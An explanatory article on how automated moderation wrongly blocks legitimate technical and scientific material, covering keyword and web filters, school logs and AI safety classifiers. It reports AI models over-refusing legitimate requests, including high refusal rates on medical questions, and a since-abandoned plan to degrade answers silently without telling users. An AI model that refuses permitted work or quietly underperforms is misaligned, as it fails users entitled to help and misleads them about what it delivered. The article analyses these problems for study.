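# False positives of automated moderation on technical and scientific discussion

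## What counts as a false positive, and where one can occur

Automated moderation uses software to decide which messages, posts, requests and accounts an online service will accept. A false positive occurs when the software blocks, removes, downgrades or flags a legitimate one. Schools and employers use automated moderation to filter the web, social platforms use it to remove posts that break their rules, and AI developers use it to keep their models from helping with weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm. These systems work mostly from text, and legitimate technical writing often resembles misuse because both use the same terms, as a toxicologist and a poisoner would.

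Suppose a hospital nurse types, "What is the lethal dose of paracetamol in adults? I'm rewriting our overdose protocol." At least six things could interfere with this message, depending on where the nurse sends it.

The simplest filter is a keyword list. The hospital's network filter compares the message with a set of stored phrases, and "lethal dose" is enough for a match. The word "protocol" does not affect the result because it is not on the list.

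Suppose the nurse instead posts the question in a nursing group on a social platform. A classifier, a statistical model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts, scores the post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to promote self-harm. The platform blocks any post that scores above a threshold it has chosen. If the nurse's post scores 0.83, the platform blocks it with a threshold of 0.80 but leaves it up with a threshold of 0.90.

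An AI chatbot may decline a request by itself. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they also place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released to the public in June 2026, describes one such instruction, which is not to give doses, timings or combinations of illegal drugs even when the user presents the question as harm reduction. Paracetamol is legal, so the nurse's question falls just outside that instruction. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes a case that shows why a developer would want the rule. In 2023 Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old Californian, asked ChatGPT how many grams of kratom, a plant-based drug, would give a strong high, and explained that he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused at first, but he kept asking it about drugs for the next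 18 months. His message and the nurse's both name a substance, ask for a quantity and give safety as the reason.

The language model may have a safeguard classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that screens what goes into or comes out of it. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promises healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks but keeps toxicology among the subjects that Fable 5 hands to a weaker model. The nurse's question is both clinical and toxicological. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so an attached copy of the old protocol could set off a block regardless of what the nurse typed.

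False positives can also occur at the level of the account. A protocol takes dozens of such questions, and together they can look more suspicious than any one of them. OpenAI warns that, for some of its GPT-5.6 models, an account with many recent requests that its systems identify as potentially risky in biology or security can temporarily face extra checks on every request. Even the nurse's question about the holiday rota would then have to wait for those checks.

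The last place an error can occur is the appeal. On a platform, a person or a second system reviews the decision and reverses or confirms it. AI products often offer a weaker remedy. For example, a thumbs-down on a response helps OpenAI improve its systems but does not immediately lift the checks on an account. Appeal statistics also leave out people who never appeal, such as a nurse who gives up after the first block.

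One product can contain several of these stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists training for safe behaviour, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it generates text, real-time scans of certain conversations, and systems that look for patterns across conversations. Small error rates can add up across stages. If five stages each wrongly and independently stopped 2% of legitimate messages, together they would stop 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Real stages are not independent, because the same alarming words can trigger all of them. If they all erred on the same messages, the total would stay at 2%.

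### Errors and thresholds

Suppose that a system screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful messages | Legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 (correct blocks) | 45 (false positives) |
| Let through | 20 (misses) | 855 (correct passes) |

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the system blocks (45 of 900, or 5%). The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through (20 of 100, or 20%). Precision is the share of blocked messages that are harmful (80 of 125, or 64%). A nurse with a legitimate question therefore has a 5% chance of being blocked, yet more than a third of the blocked messages a moderator reviews are legitimate. The base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful, is 10% here. In practice it is usually far lower, which lowers precision even if the classifier stays the same.

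Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. To reduce both, the operator needs a classifier that better distinguishes posts that break the rules from posts that don't.

The table takes for granted that somebody has already sorted the messages into columns. With technical subjects that is often the hard part.

### Dual-use requests

A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. In biology, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The standard case in computer security is searching for vulnerabilities, which defenders do to patch them and attackers do to exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes such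 searches as ambiguous. In AI research, engineers who want to train a model across thousands of chips need the same techniques whatever they plan to build, and Anthropic restricts some help with these techniques because it could speed up rival developers who lack comparable safeguards.

Experts can sort such requests, but not by applying a formula. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a study of how AI models handle security questions, three cybersecurity experts narrowed 300 candidate requests to 150: 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. The ambiguous requests involved a dual-use capability or left out the target, the setting or the authorisation, so either limited help or a refusal was plausible. The experts had to discuss the borderline cases because the answer often depended on details missing from the request.

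This limits what better reading of the text can achieve, because the person making a request can omit or lie about whether the network's owner has agreed to a test. The study also kept only requests on which all three experts agreed, so its categories are probably more clear-cut than any in live traffic.

### Three errors under one name

Some false positives are misreadings, in which the system applies a rule to a request the rule does not cover. A platform makes this error when it removes the nurse's post for promoting self-harm. Anthropic reported another case in June 2026, after it had trained a new classifier to stop one method of getting around Fable 5's security safeguards. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. More training data and better-written instructions can reduce these errors.

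They don't help a harmless person whose request does fall under the rule. When a virologist asks Fable 5 for help with molecular design and gets a weaker model, the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended. The virologist's objection is to the rule, which Anthropic could narrow. Anthropic could also offer verified access, meaning looser safeguards for users whose identity and work someone has checked.

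A developer may also block requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the range of probably benign requests that a classifier flags so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5's security classifiers than in any earlier launch, and said they would block many more benign requests as a result.

Developers do not all count the same things as false positives. Anthropic's post on biology safeguards first defines a false positive as a classifier firing on "out-of-scope content", which could cover both misreadings and blocks within the margin, but later uses the term only for the margin. Neither definition covers professional dual-use research, which Fable 5 still blocks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tool Codex, uses a broader definition that covers "legitimate or non-cybersecurity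 activity". This includes the work of honest security testers as well as that of programmers the system mistook for security testers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was better at avoiding "unnecessary refusals to harmless requests", but how much that covers depends on who decided which requests were harmless.

The blocked expert has no reason to draw these distinctions. Suppose a virology department is blocked 100 times in a month: 10 blocks are misreadings, 20 fall within the safety margin, and 70 are on real dual-use work by people with no bad intent. The developer could report 10 or 30 false positives and the department would report 100, and each count would be correct under its own definition.

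### Rates and their units

Even with an agreed definition of a false positive, a percentage is meaningful only if its denominator is stated. Published figures on blocks and refusals by Fable 5 range from 0.01% to 99.4%, and they are compatible because they use different denominators.

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's system card and is a rate per test prompt. The company wrote benign prompts on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the model declined 0.01% of them through the programming interface (API) and 0.49% in the Claude app. This measures over-refusal, which is when a language model refuses a request it should have answered. The app test allowed automatic switching to a weaker model, so a prompt that the weaker model answered probably did not count as a refusal.

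At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can hold many messages, so the rate per message may be much lower. If each message independently had a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, a 20-message session would have about a 4.9% chance of triggering one. The session figure also includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it averages over people who never mention biology or security. An average of 5% could therefore mean that most users see no blocks while a few see one in nearly every session.

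The highest figure is a rate per question on a specialised test. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to the model through the API. It refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of 1,122 cases from a benchmark on diagnosing rare diseases. These rates cover medical questions, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user is blocked. Likewise, the session figure can't be used to estimate how often a geneticist is blocked.

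Rates per user or per organisation don't show how unevenly blocks fall. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's original estimate that a restriction on requests about building frontier language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests overall, the restriction would affect 30% of their requests. The share would be smaller if they sent more requests than average.

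Developers also announce relative cuts, which don't show the resulting rate unless the starting rate is known. Anthropic said that its August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, and Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. An 85% cut would lower a rate of 20% to 3%, and a rate of 2% to 0.3%.

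Social platforms often publish an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 50 of the removals, and the platform reverses 25. The overturn rate is 50%, but the known errors are only 2.5% of all removals. Anywhere from none to all of the 950 removals that weren't appealed could also be wrong.

### What a block costs the user

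Removing a post affects its readers as well as its author. If the nurse's question is removed from the group, a colleague who knows the answer never sees it.

A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but the user can see that and reword the question or look elsewhere. When it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI argued that a choice between answering fully and refusing suits dual-use subjects badly, since a model can often answer safely in general terms, and it began to train its models to give partial answers. A partial answer helps a student who wants to understand why paracetamol damages the liver, but it helps the nurse much less because the nurse needs the number.

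With a fallback, the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In the Claude apps, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger the same safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation. Developers who use the API get a block unless they have set up a fallback. To deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, so a biologist can be charged for a request that was wrongly blocked.

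OpenAI's extra checks delay the response. The user then sees either the answer or a notice that the content cannot be shown. Users may be able to retry on a faster, less capable model.

Silent degradation is harder to deal with, because the user does not know it has happened. In the case Willison described, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at certain AI development tasks without telling the user, by altering prompts or adjusting the model's internal workings. A researcher who received a poor answer could have spent days looking for the fault in their own code, with no block to report or appeal. After researchers protested, Anthropic dropped the plan and, within days of the launch, replaced it with a visible fallback.

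A mistaken suspension harms the user most, because they lose the whole account, including work that was never flagged. OpenAI treats bans as part of its defence in biology, reasoning that somebody trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, which frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. Legitimate laboratory work also requires this kind of troubleshooting.

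## Keyword lists and web filters

The crudest keyword filters search for forbidden strings of letters, even inside longer words. In April 1996 the profanity filter at AOL, an American internet provider, stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. People have since called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. Scientific words trigger it easily. A filter for "anal" also catches "analysis" and "analyte", one for "tit" catches "titration", and one for "rapist" catches "therapist".

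More than 20 years later, the problem still affected web addresses. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, studied British web filters in *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*. It found sites that filters had apparently blocked because of letters inside a surname or because two harmless words ran together. Addresses contain no spaces, so software cannot easily tell where one word ends and the next begins.

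The simple fix in ordinary text is to match only complete words, which lets "Scunthorpe" and "titration" pass. Whole-word matching still fails when the listed word is itself a technical term, as palaeontologists discovered in 2020.

At an online annual meeting of the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology, a profanity filter censored the questions attendees typed to speakers. When Thomas Holtz, a tyrannosaur expert at the University of Maryland, wrote about the Hell Creek Formation, a famous source of dinosaur fossils, the filter replaced "Hell" with four asterisks. Smithsonian magazine's *Hypersensitive Profanity Filter Censors ‘Bone’ at Paleontology Conference* lists other words it removed, including "bone", "pubis", "stream", "crack" and "enlargement". The word list came ready-made with the conference platform, according to Vice's *A Profanity Filter Banned the Word ‘Bone’ at a Paleontology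 Conference*. Jack Tseng, a palaeontologist at Berkeley, tested slang terms and found that the filter banned "Wang", the surname of several people in his field, but allowed "Johnson", although both are slang for "penis".

The meeting recovered quickly. Holtz set up a spreadsheet of banned words, the organisers contacted the platform company, and its programmers removed words from the list as attendees found them. The asterisks helped by showing everyone which word had been blocked. Nobody counted how many questions the filter altered, so the error rate is unknown. The harm was small, and one attendee enjoyed writing "Heck Creek". The company's chief executive said the filter had been "too tight" and could not explain why "bone" was on the list.

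### From words to whole sites

Schools and internet providers mostly filter by site. Virtually all American school districts buy filters from companies that sort the web into categories, according to The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024). The district decides which categories to block, and the software checks each address a student visits against the company's list.

Sometimes the company puts a site in the wrong category. Open Rights Group found about 100 sites of drain-cleaning businesses that British filters had blocked at some point, perhaps because the word "unblock" also appears on sites that help people get around filters. Other sites are in the right category but are still a bad choice to block. *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers’ Web Filters* (Rowe and King, 2015) describes a site that helps lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender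 people stop smoking. BT, a large British provider, blocked it because it discusses tobacco, and BT's category did not distinguish between promoting smoking and giving it up.

Encryption makes category lists less precise. When a site uses HTTPS, the encrypted connection that is now standard, a provider can tell which site a customer is visiting but not which page, so it has to block the whole site or none of it. A provider could block a small forum on drug safety because of one thread. Reddit hosts a great deal of pornography, but Open Rights Group found that only BT's strictest setting blocked it.

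No company can sort the whole web by hand, so software classifies most pages. One method scores each page on many words together, as spam filters do with email. Suppose a filter adds 4 points for "breast", 5 for "rape" and 3 for "sexual", subtracts 3 each for "tumour" and "biopsy", and blocks any page that scores above 6. A page about breast biopsies that mentions tumours scores −2 and passes, although a keyword list containing "breast" would have blocked it. A page for survivors of rape and sexual assault scores 8 and is blocked. The operator could subtract points for "counselling", but pornographic sites could then add the word to get past the filter.

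Real filters make this error too. Open Rights Group recorded at least 59 blocked sites that support survivors of domestic violence or sexual abuse, and said the sites' vocabulary was the likely reason. Scoring also makes errors harder to trace. The palaeontologists could ask for "bone" to be removed from the list, but a total of 8 comes from several words together.

### What stricter settings block

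The most careful measurement of wrongly blocked health information is a 2002 study by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They imitated teenagers looking things up online by running 24 searches on health topics and 6 for pornography, then sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They tested seven filtering products, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three levels of strictness. The percentages below are their averages across products, and the counts are those averages multiplied by the sample sizes.

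| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% (about 35) | 87% (about 449) |
| Moderate | 5% (about 123) | 90% (about 464) |
| Most restrictive | 24% (about 592) | 91% (about 470) |

Moving from the lowest setting to the middle one blocks about 15 more pornographic sites and 89 more health sites, or roughly six health sites for each pornographic one. Moving from the middle setting to the strictest blocks about five more pornographic sites and 469 more health sites, a ratio of around 90 to 1, though rounding to whole percentages could easily double or halve that ratio. At the strictest setting, filters block more health sites than pornographic ones.

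Stricter settings block little more pornography because the lowest setting already catches most of it, leaving only about 67 sites. The companies have presumably never catalogued these sites, or their software fails to recognise them, and a stricter setting does little about either problem.

Stricter settings also tend to block more subjects. BT's parental controls, as Rowe and King describe them, had a "light" level that covered pornography, drugs, alcohol, tobacco, dating, and hate and self-harm. The "moderate" level added nudity, weapons, gambling and social networking, and the "strict" level added fashion, games, file-sharing and media streaming. Richardson and colleagues set their lowest level to block only pornography, so the products probably blocked many of the extra health sites at higher levels because those settings covered more subjects, and better software would not have prevented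 that. The choice of product mattered much less than the choice of setting. At the lowest level, the best product blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst blocked 2.3%.

Blocking rates were above average for some search terms. Even at the lowest setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health sites found in searches for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". The Advocate (2002) reported that the blocked pages included one on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one on birth control from the Food and Drug Administration.

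KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) found that filters could block pornography effectively without much loss of health information, provided they were not set to their strictest level. But the 1.4% figure, the one most favourable to filters, applied to the lowest level, which few institutions used. InternetNews' *Study* describes a survey of 20 school districts and library systems in which only one used it. Caroline Richardson, the lead researcher, told the Associated Press (2002) that the people least likely to have internet access at home were also at the highest risk for some of the medical problems they might need to look up.

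The web and filtering products have changed too much since 2002 for these percentages to apply to current filters. The pattern is more likely to have lasted, because companies still sell stricter filtering as a longer list of blocked subjects.

### British filters and unblocking requests

In 2013 the British government persuaded the four largest broadband providers to offer filters to every household. Mobile networks already had them, usually switched on by default. For its Blocked project, Open Rights Group bought filtered connections from the main providers and wrote software to request web addresses through each one and record which were blocked.

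Rowe and King analysed about 6.3 million of these requests, made up to March 2015 (King worked for Open Rights Group). They judged what each filter should have blocked by comparing its published categories with DMOZ, a volunteer-run web directory. They write that the filters wrongly blocked between 2% and 6% of addresses, but their results table gives false positive rates of 0.002 to 0.006, or 0.2% to 0.6%. BT's other scores in the table are arithmetically consistent with 0.6% but not 6%, so the text probably has a misplaced decimal point.

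Precision was poor even for the lower range. Of the addresses TalkTalk blocked, 48% belonged to a category it meant to block, compared with 42% for BT and 8% for Vodafone. This is largely because few websites fall into the forbidden categories. The filters also missed between 30% (O2) and 82% (TalkTalk) of the addresses they should have blocked.

The precision figures depend on the DMOZ directory, which had no category for hate or self-harm. The broadband filters were supposed to block both, so a correct block of a self-harm site could count as an error, making these filters look worse than they were. But the analysis also left out the 15% of addresses that DMOZ did not list, and Rowe and King suspect that filters did worse on obscure sites. They saw accuracy fall as the project moved from popular sites to smaller ones that the public had submitted. Many technical sites are small, so filters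 may be less accurate on them too.

In meetings with Open Rights Group, the providers gave a far lower estimate, claiming to misclassify 0.01% of sites. By 2019 the project had tested 23.3 million sites on BT's filter, which blocked 284,242 of them. An error rate of 0.01% would mean about 2,300 mistakes. Even if all of them were wrongful blocks, only about 0.8% of BT's blocks would be wrong, whereas Rowe and King's precision figure implies that 58% of blocks were wrong. The two samples differ, and the two sides probably define an error differently. BT, for example, may regard its block on the stop-smoking site as correct.

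Britain's four mobile networks all follow the same published standard for what to block, so comparing them can show errors without settling the argument over definitions. Of roughly 174,000 sites that at least one network blocked, all four blocked only 42%. For each of the rest, at least one network must have departed from the standard by wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing the site.

The project also forwards requests to unblock sites. From 2017 to early 2019 it sent providers 1,881 requests about 857 sites, and 1,367 of the requests (73%) ended with the site unblocked. The providers rejected 61 and left 407 unresolved. Open Rights Group judged that 197 of the unresolved requests concerned sites outside the provider's own blocking rules. Results varied widely by type of site.

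| Type of site | Sites reported | Later unblocked |
|---|---|---|
| Science and medical science | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Advice on drugs, alcohol and abuse | 52 | 44 (85%) |
| Counselling and mental health | 122 | 98 (80%) |
| Health | 25 | 19 (76%) |
| Education and academic reference | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Technology and software | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| VPNs and security tools | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| Pornography and escort services | 40 | 1 (3%) |

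Like the overturn rates of social platforms, these figures are not false positive rates, and people tend to report sites they already believe are harmless. A site may also have been unblocked because the filtering company changed its list for a reason unrelated to the report. Still, 98 counselling and mental health sites had been inaccessible to some households until somebody noticed.

Computing sites did much worse than medical ones. Many of these blocks followed a rule, because providers block VPNs, which encrypt a user's traffic and send it through another server and so can be used to get around filters. But Open Rights Group also found blocks that look like errors, on administration panels, email log-in pages and the internal address for employees of the software company Automattic. It suspects that filters misclassified these pages because their technical language resembles that of VPNs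 or hacking tools.

### School logs

American schools filter web content because the Children's Internet Protection Act, passed in 2000, makes filtering a condition of federal subsidies for internet access. The law requires them to keep obscene or harmful images from students but sets no penalty for blocking too much.

The Markup, a news organisation, asked 26 school districts for records of the sites their filters had blocked, and 16 supplied them. The 16 districts logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. That total is nearly useless as a measure of false positives, because it includes correct blocks and there is no count of the requests that went through. One visit to a page can also produce many blocks, since the filter may stop each advertisement and image separately. *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) adds that the records mix students with staff and guests.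 The sample was not random, because The Markup started with the 15 districts that had banned the most books.

In the 13 districts that released category data, filters blocked games and social media far more often than pornography and nudity, which were not among the ten most-blocked categories in any district. The districts probably wanted games and social media blocked. Nine districts also blocked sites in a "health" category. In Forsyth County, Georgia, the filter blocked a physics lesson on YouTube. In Manatee County, Florida, the logs show that the filter blocked Google Scholar, academic journals and dictionaries, although the district's technology chief, Scott Hansen, said that many of the blocked sites were blocked only for guests.

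Hansen also told The Markup that the most widely used filters now categorise sites well, and that few teachers ask for a site to be unblocked. The low number of requests is weak evidence of accuracy, because ten of the 16 districts gave students no way to appeal, and some of the students and teachers The Markup interviewed had given up asking. British officials also relied on a lack of complaints in 2015, when a working group reported that no site owner had complained of wrongful blocking through the official channel. Open Rights Group attributes this to most owners never suspecting that their site is blocked.

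Filter logs could provide better evidence. WIRED obtained 36 gigabytes of them from Albuquerque's schools, covering January 2022 to August 2023, for *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine*. A researcher with similar logs could judge a random sample of blocks by hand and calculate the filter's precision.

In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, about 70% of both teachers and students said that web filters get in the way of assignments, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025). In the previous survey, 57% of teachers said filters made assignments hard to complete. Three-quarters of teachers also said that students use workarounds. Supporters of filtering also complain about overblocking. In *Parents' Survey*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Tutor (2025)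 objects mainly that filters let obscene material through, but acknowledges that they can block too much information on medical treatment, drugs and alcohol. These answers can't be turned into a block rate, because a student who loses one source a term and a student who loses ten may both say that the filter gets in the way.

### Why operators still use lists

A word list costs almost nothing to run, and it is easy to test in advance because the same text always gets the same result. The palaeontologists' society could have run the previous year's abstracts through the filter and found the problem with "bone" within minutes. When a list flags the wrong text, somebody can delete the word responsible and know that the fix has worked, which a developer can't do with a language model that wrongly flags security vocabulary.

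Companies that sell school filters usually treat the contents of their categories as proprietary, so districts choose which categories to block without knowing everything each one covers. Open Rights Group has asked filtering companies to open their lists to public inspection and correction.

AI products still use keyword lists too. Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure, cloud services that other companies use to build such products, let customers add their own banned words to the classifiers the services provide. A developer can also run a list as a first stage, since matching text takes far less computation than running a model on it. The effect on experts depends on what happens after a match. If a match blocks the message, the nurse who asks about a lethal dose of paracetamol is no better off than on the hospital network. If a match only sends the message to a classifier that scores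 the whole text, the list can be broad without blocking anyone, and the classifier and its threshold determine whether the nurse gets an answer.

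## Scores, thresholds and the rarity of misuse

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that anyone can download. A language model first reads the message, along with any earlier conversation, and turns it into a long list of numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

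*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) gives the score in a similar system as p = σ(g(h)), where h is the list of numbers, g reduces it to a single total z, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of −4 gives a score of 0.02, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 1.6 gives 0.83. Iris produces 14 of these scores, one for each category of harm (such as biological weapons or self-harm), and flags the message if any score reaches the threshold.

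The classifier scores the whole message, so the word "protocol" can lower the score when the nurse asks about a lethal dose. But the labels on its training examples, harmful or harmless, limit how accurate a classifier can be. A panel of language models supplied many of Iris's labels. In a check of 2,574 requests, the panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators 88% of the time, so a classifier that reproduced the panel's labels perfectly would still disagree with that majority on about one request in eight.

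### Moving the threshold

Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests, some of them deliberately borderline. Iris caught 88.6% of the harmful requests when its threshold was set to flag at most 10% of the safe ones, and 78.6% when the threshold was raised to flag at most 5%. The higher threshold flagged about 86 fewer safe requests but missed 148 more harmful ones.

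Miss rates at the same threshold also vary by subject. At the 5% setting, Iris caught 88% of harmful requests related to grooming but only 61% of those related to chemical weapons. An operator can set a separate threshold for each category. Ovalle and colleagues advise choosing thresholds on a labelled sample of the operator's own traffic, because error rates may differ from those in the test.

Responses were easier to classify than requests. At the same 5% limit, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses. A user can hide the purpose of a request, but, as Na argues, the evidence that a response is harmful usually appears in the response itself. This advantage is smaller for dual-use subjects.

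Some systems barely allow this kind of adjustment. A reasoning model writes out an argument before giving its verdict, and its scores then tend to be close to 0 or 1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model tested alongside Iris, caught 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit but only 46.6% at the 5% limit.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Let b be the base rate, f the false positive rate and d the detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the system catches (1 minus the miss rate). Out of N requests, bN are harmful, and the system blocks dbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N are legitimate, and it blocks f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct blocks by all blocks gives the precision, and N cancels out:

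precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are misuse (these numbers are invented). Its classifier catches 95% of the misuse and blocks 0.5% of the legitimate requests, producing 95 correct blocks and about 5,000 false alarms. Precision is therefore 95/5,095, or about 1.9%, so roughly 98 of every 100 blocks are mistakes, although both error rates sound low.

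Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise precision only to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 16%. The table shows precision for other combinations, with the detection rate fixed at 95%.

| Base rate | 5% of legitimate requests blocked | 0.5% blocked | 0.05% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 16% | 66% |
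| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 16% |

Low rates like those in the last column are possible in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system refused 0.05% of production traffic. It is harder to determine which row applies, because operators rarely know the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

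The formula is simpler when written in odds. The odds that a blocked request is harmful equal the odds before the check, b/(1 − b), multiplied by d/f. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violent crime, calls d/f the likelihood ratio. In the chatbot example it is 190, so a harmful request is 190 times as likely to be blocked as a legitimate one. For half the blocks to be correct, the ratio would have to be about 10,000.

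Computer security has had this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave precision at about 2%, and Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms. When an AI product blocks requests automatically, false alarms affect users rather than a security officer, and the developer may not notice them.

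When harmful messages are rare in practice, a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages overstates precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, ran such a test on Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. For English messages about social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up money or access, the service caught 92.5% of harmful messages and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its precision was 95.7%. If only 1% of real messages were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%.

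In three of the six categories, the service flagged no harmless English messages. But each category had fewer than 120 of them, so the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. A tester needs about 6,000 harmless messages without a false positive to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%. Language models wrote Tuzhykov's test messages, and a software company paid for the study, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

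### How an average hides experts

The 0.5% false positive rate in the chatbot example is an average over all users. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests are legitimate ones from biologists, and that the classifier blocks 30% of them. Biologists then account for 3,000 of the 5,000 false alarms. The other 2,000 are spread over nearly 990,000 legitimate requests from everyone else, a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

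At 20 questions a day, a biologist would be blocked six times a day and anyone else about once every 25 days.

The average also changes little when the biologists' rate changes. If that rate doubled to 60%, the average would rise only from 0.5% to 0.8%. Halving it to 15% would lower the average to 0.35%, but the developer could get the same average by cutting everyone else's false alarms from 2,000 to 500 and doing nothing for biologists.

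Precision can also differ between groups. Suppose all 100 harmful requests concern biology, and only the biologists send legitimate requests about it. Then about 3% of the biology blocks are correct, and every block on other subjects is a mistake. The operator could remove those 2,000 mistaken blocks on other subjects without missing any misuse, but would need to calculate precision separately for each subject to discover this.

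### Text unlike the training examples

One reason a classifier may do badly on experts' messages is that it was trained on other people's. Engineers call this difference between the training text and the text a system handles in use "distribution shift". Patterns that indicated harm in the training text may not indicate it in experts' messages.

On 28 June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's channel for "harmful and dangerous" content while he was presenting a chess podcast. It restored the channel within 24 hours but gave no specific reason. Radić suspected that talk of "black against white" had caused the block.

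*Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020) tested whether chess talk could confuse hate-speech classifiers, using 681,995 comments on 8,818 videos from five popular chess channels. A classifier trained on Twitter posts flagged 1.25% of the comments, and one trained on posts from a white supremacist forum flagged 0.43%.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh then checked 1,000 randomly chosen flagged comments by hand. Of these, 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and 5.7% were unclear. The 82.4%, which they call a false positive rate, is the share of errors among flagged comments, and it corresponds to a precision of between 11.9% and 17.6%. The share of legitimate comments flagged was far lower. In samples of 100 flagged comments from each classifier, 87% of the Twitter classifier's flags and 82% of the forum classifier's were wrong, so the two classifiers wrongly flagged about 1.1%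 and 0.35% of all the comments, respectively.

A classifier can have low precision without distribution shift. Hate speech is probably rare on chess channels, so even a classifier trained on chess comments could have low precision there. The wording of the wrongly flagged comments is better evidence of distribution shift. They often contained words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat", and one began, "White's attack on Black is brutal." The study did not test YouTube's own system, so it cannot explain what happened to Radić.

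False positive rates do not depend on how rare harm is, so comparing them on familiar and unfamiliar text gives a cleaner test. Shire and Kim (2026) made this comparison in *PIDS-Bench* for detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system ignore its instructions. The best detector they trained wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts similar to its training data and 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts chosen from public collections for touching on subjects such as security or instructions to AI models. They chose these 872 prompts to be difficult, so the 31.4% doesn't estimate how often the detector would err in ordinary use.

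A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. In one training run, 32.1% of a larger set of difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, and only about 5% scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could therefore have prevented false positives on at most about 5% of the prompts. Extra training on harmless security prompts written for the purpose almost eliminated errors on similar prompts, but most of the errors on prompts from the public collections remained. Shire and Kim did not test whether training examples closer to the public prompts would have worked better.

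False positive rates vary between kinds of specialist text. A simpler detector in the same study flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts but 25% of 250 harmless legal ones. The service that Tuzhykov tested flagged none of 133 texts that warned or taught people about subjects such as fraud and bullying. Developers therefore have to measure false positives separately for each field.

### When a block is worth its cost

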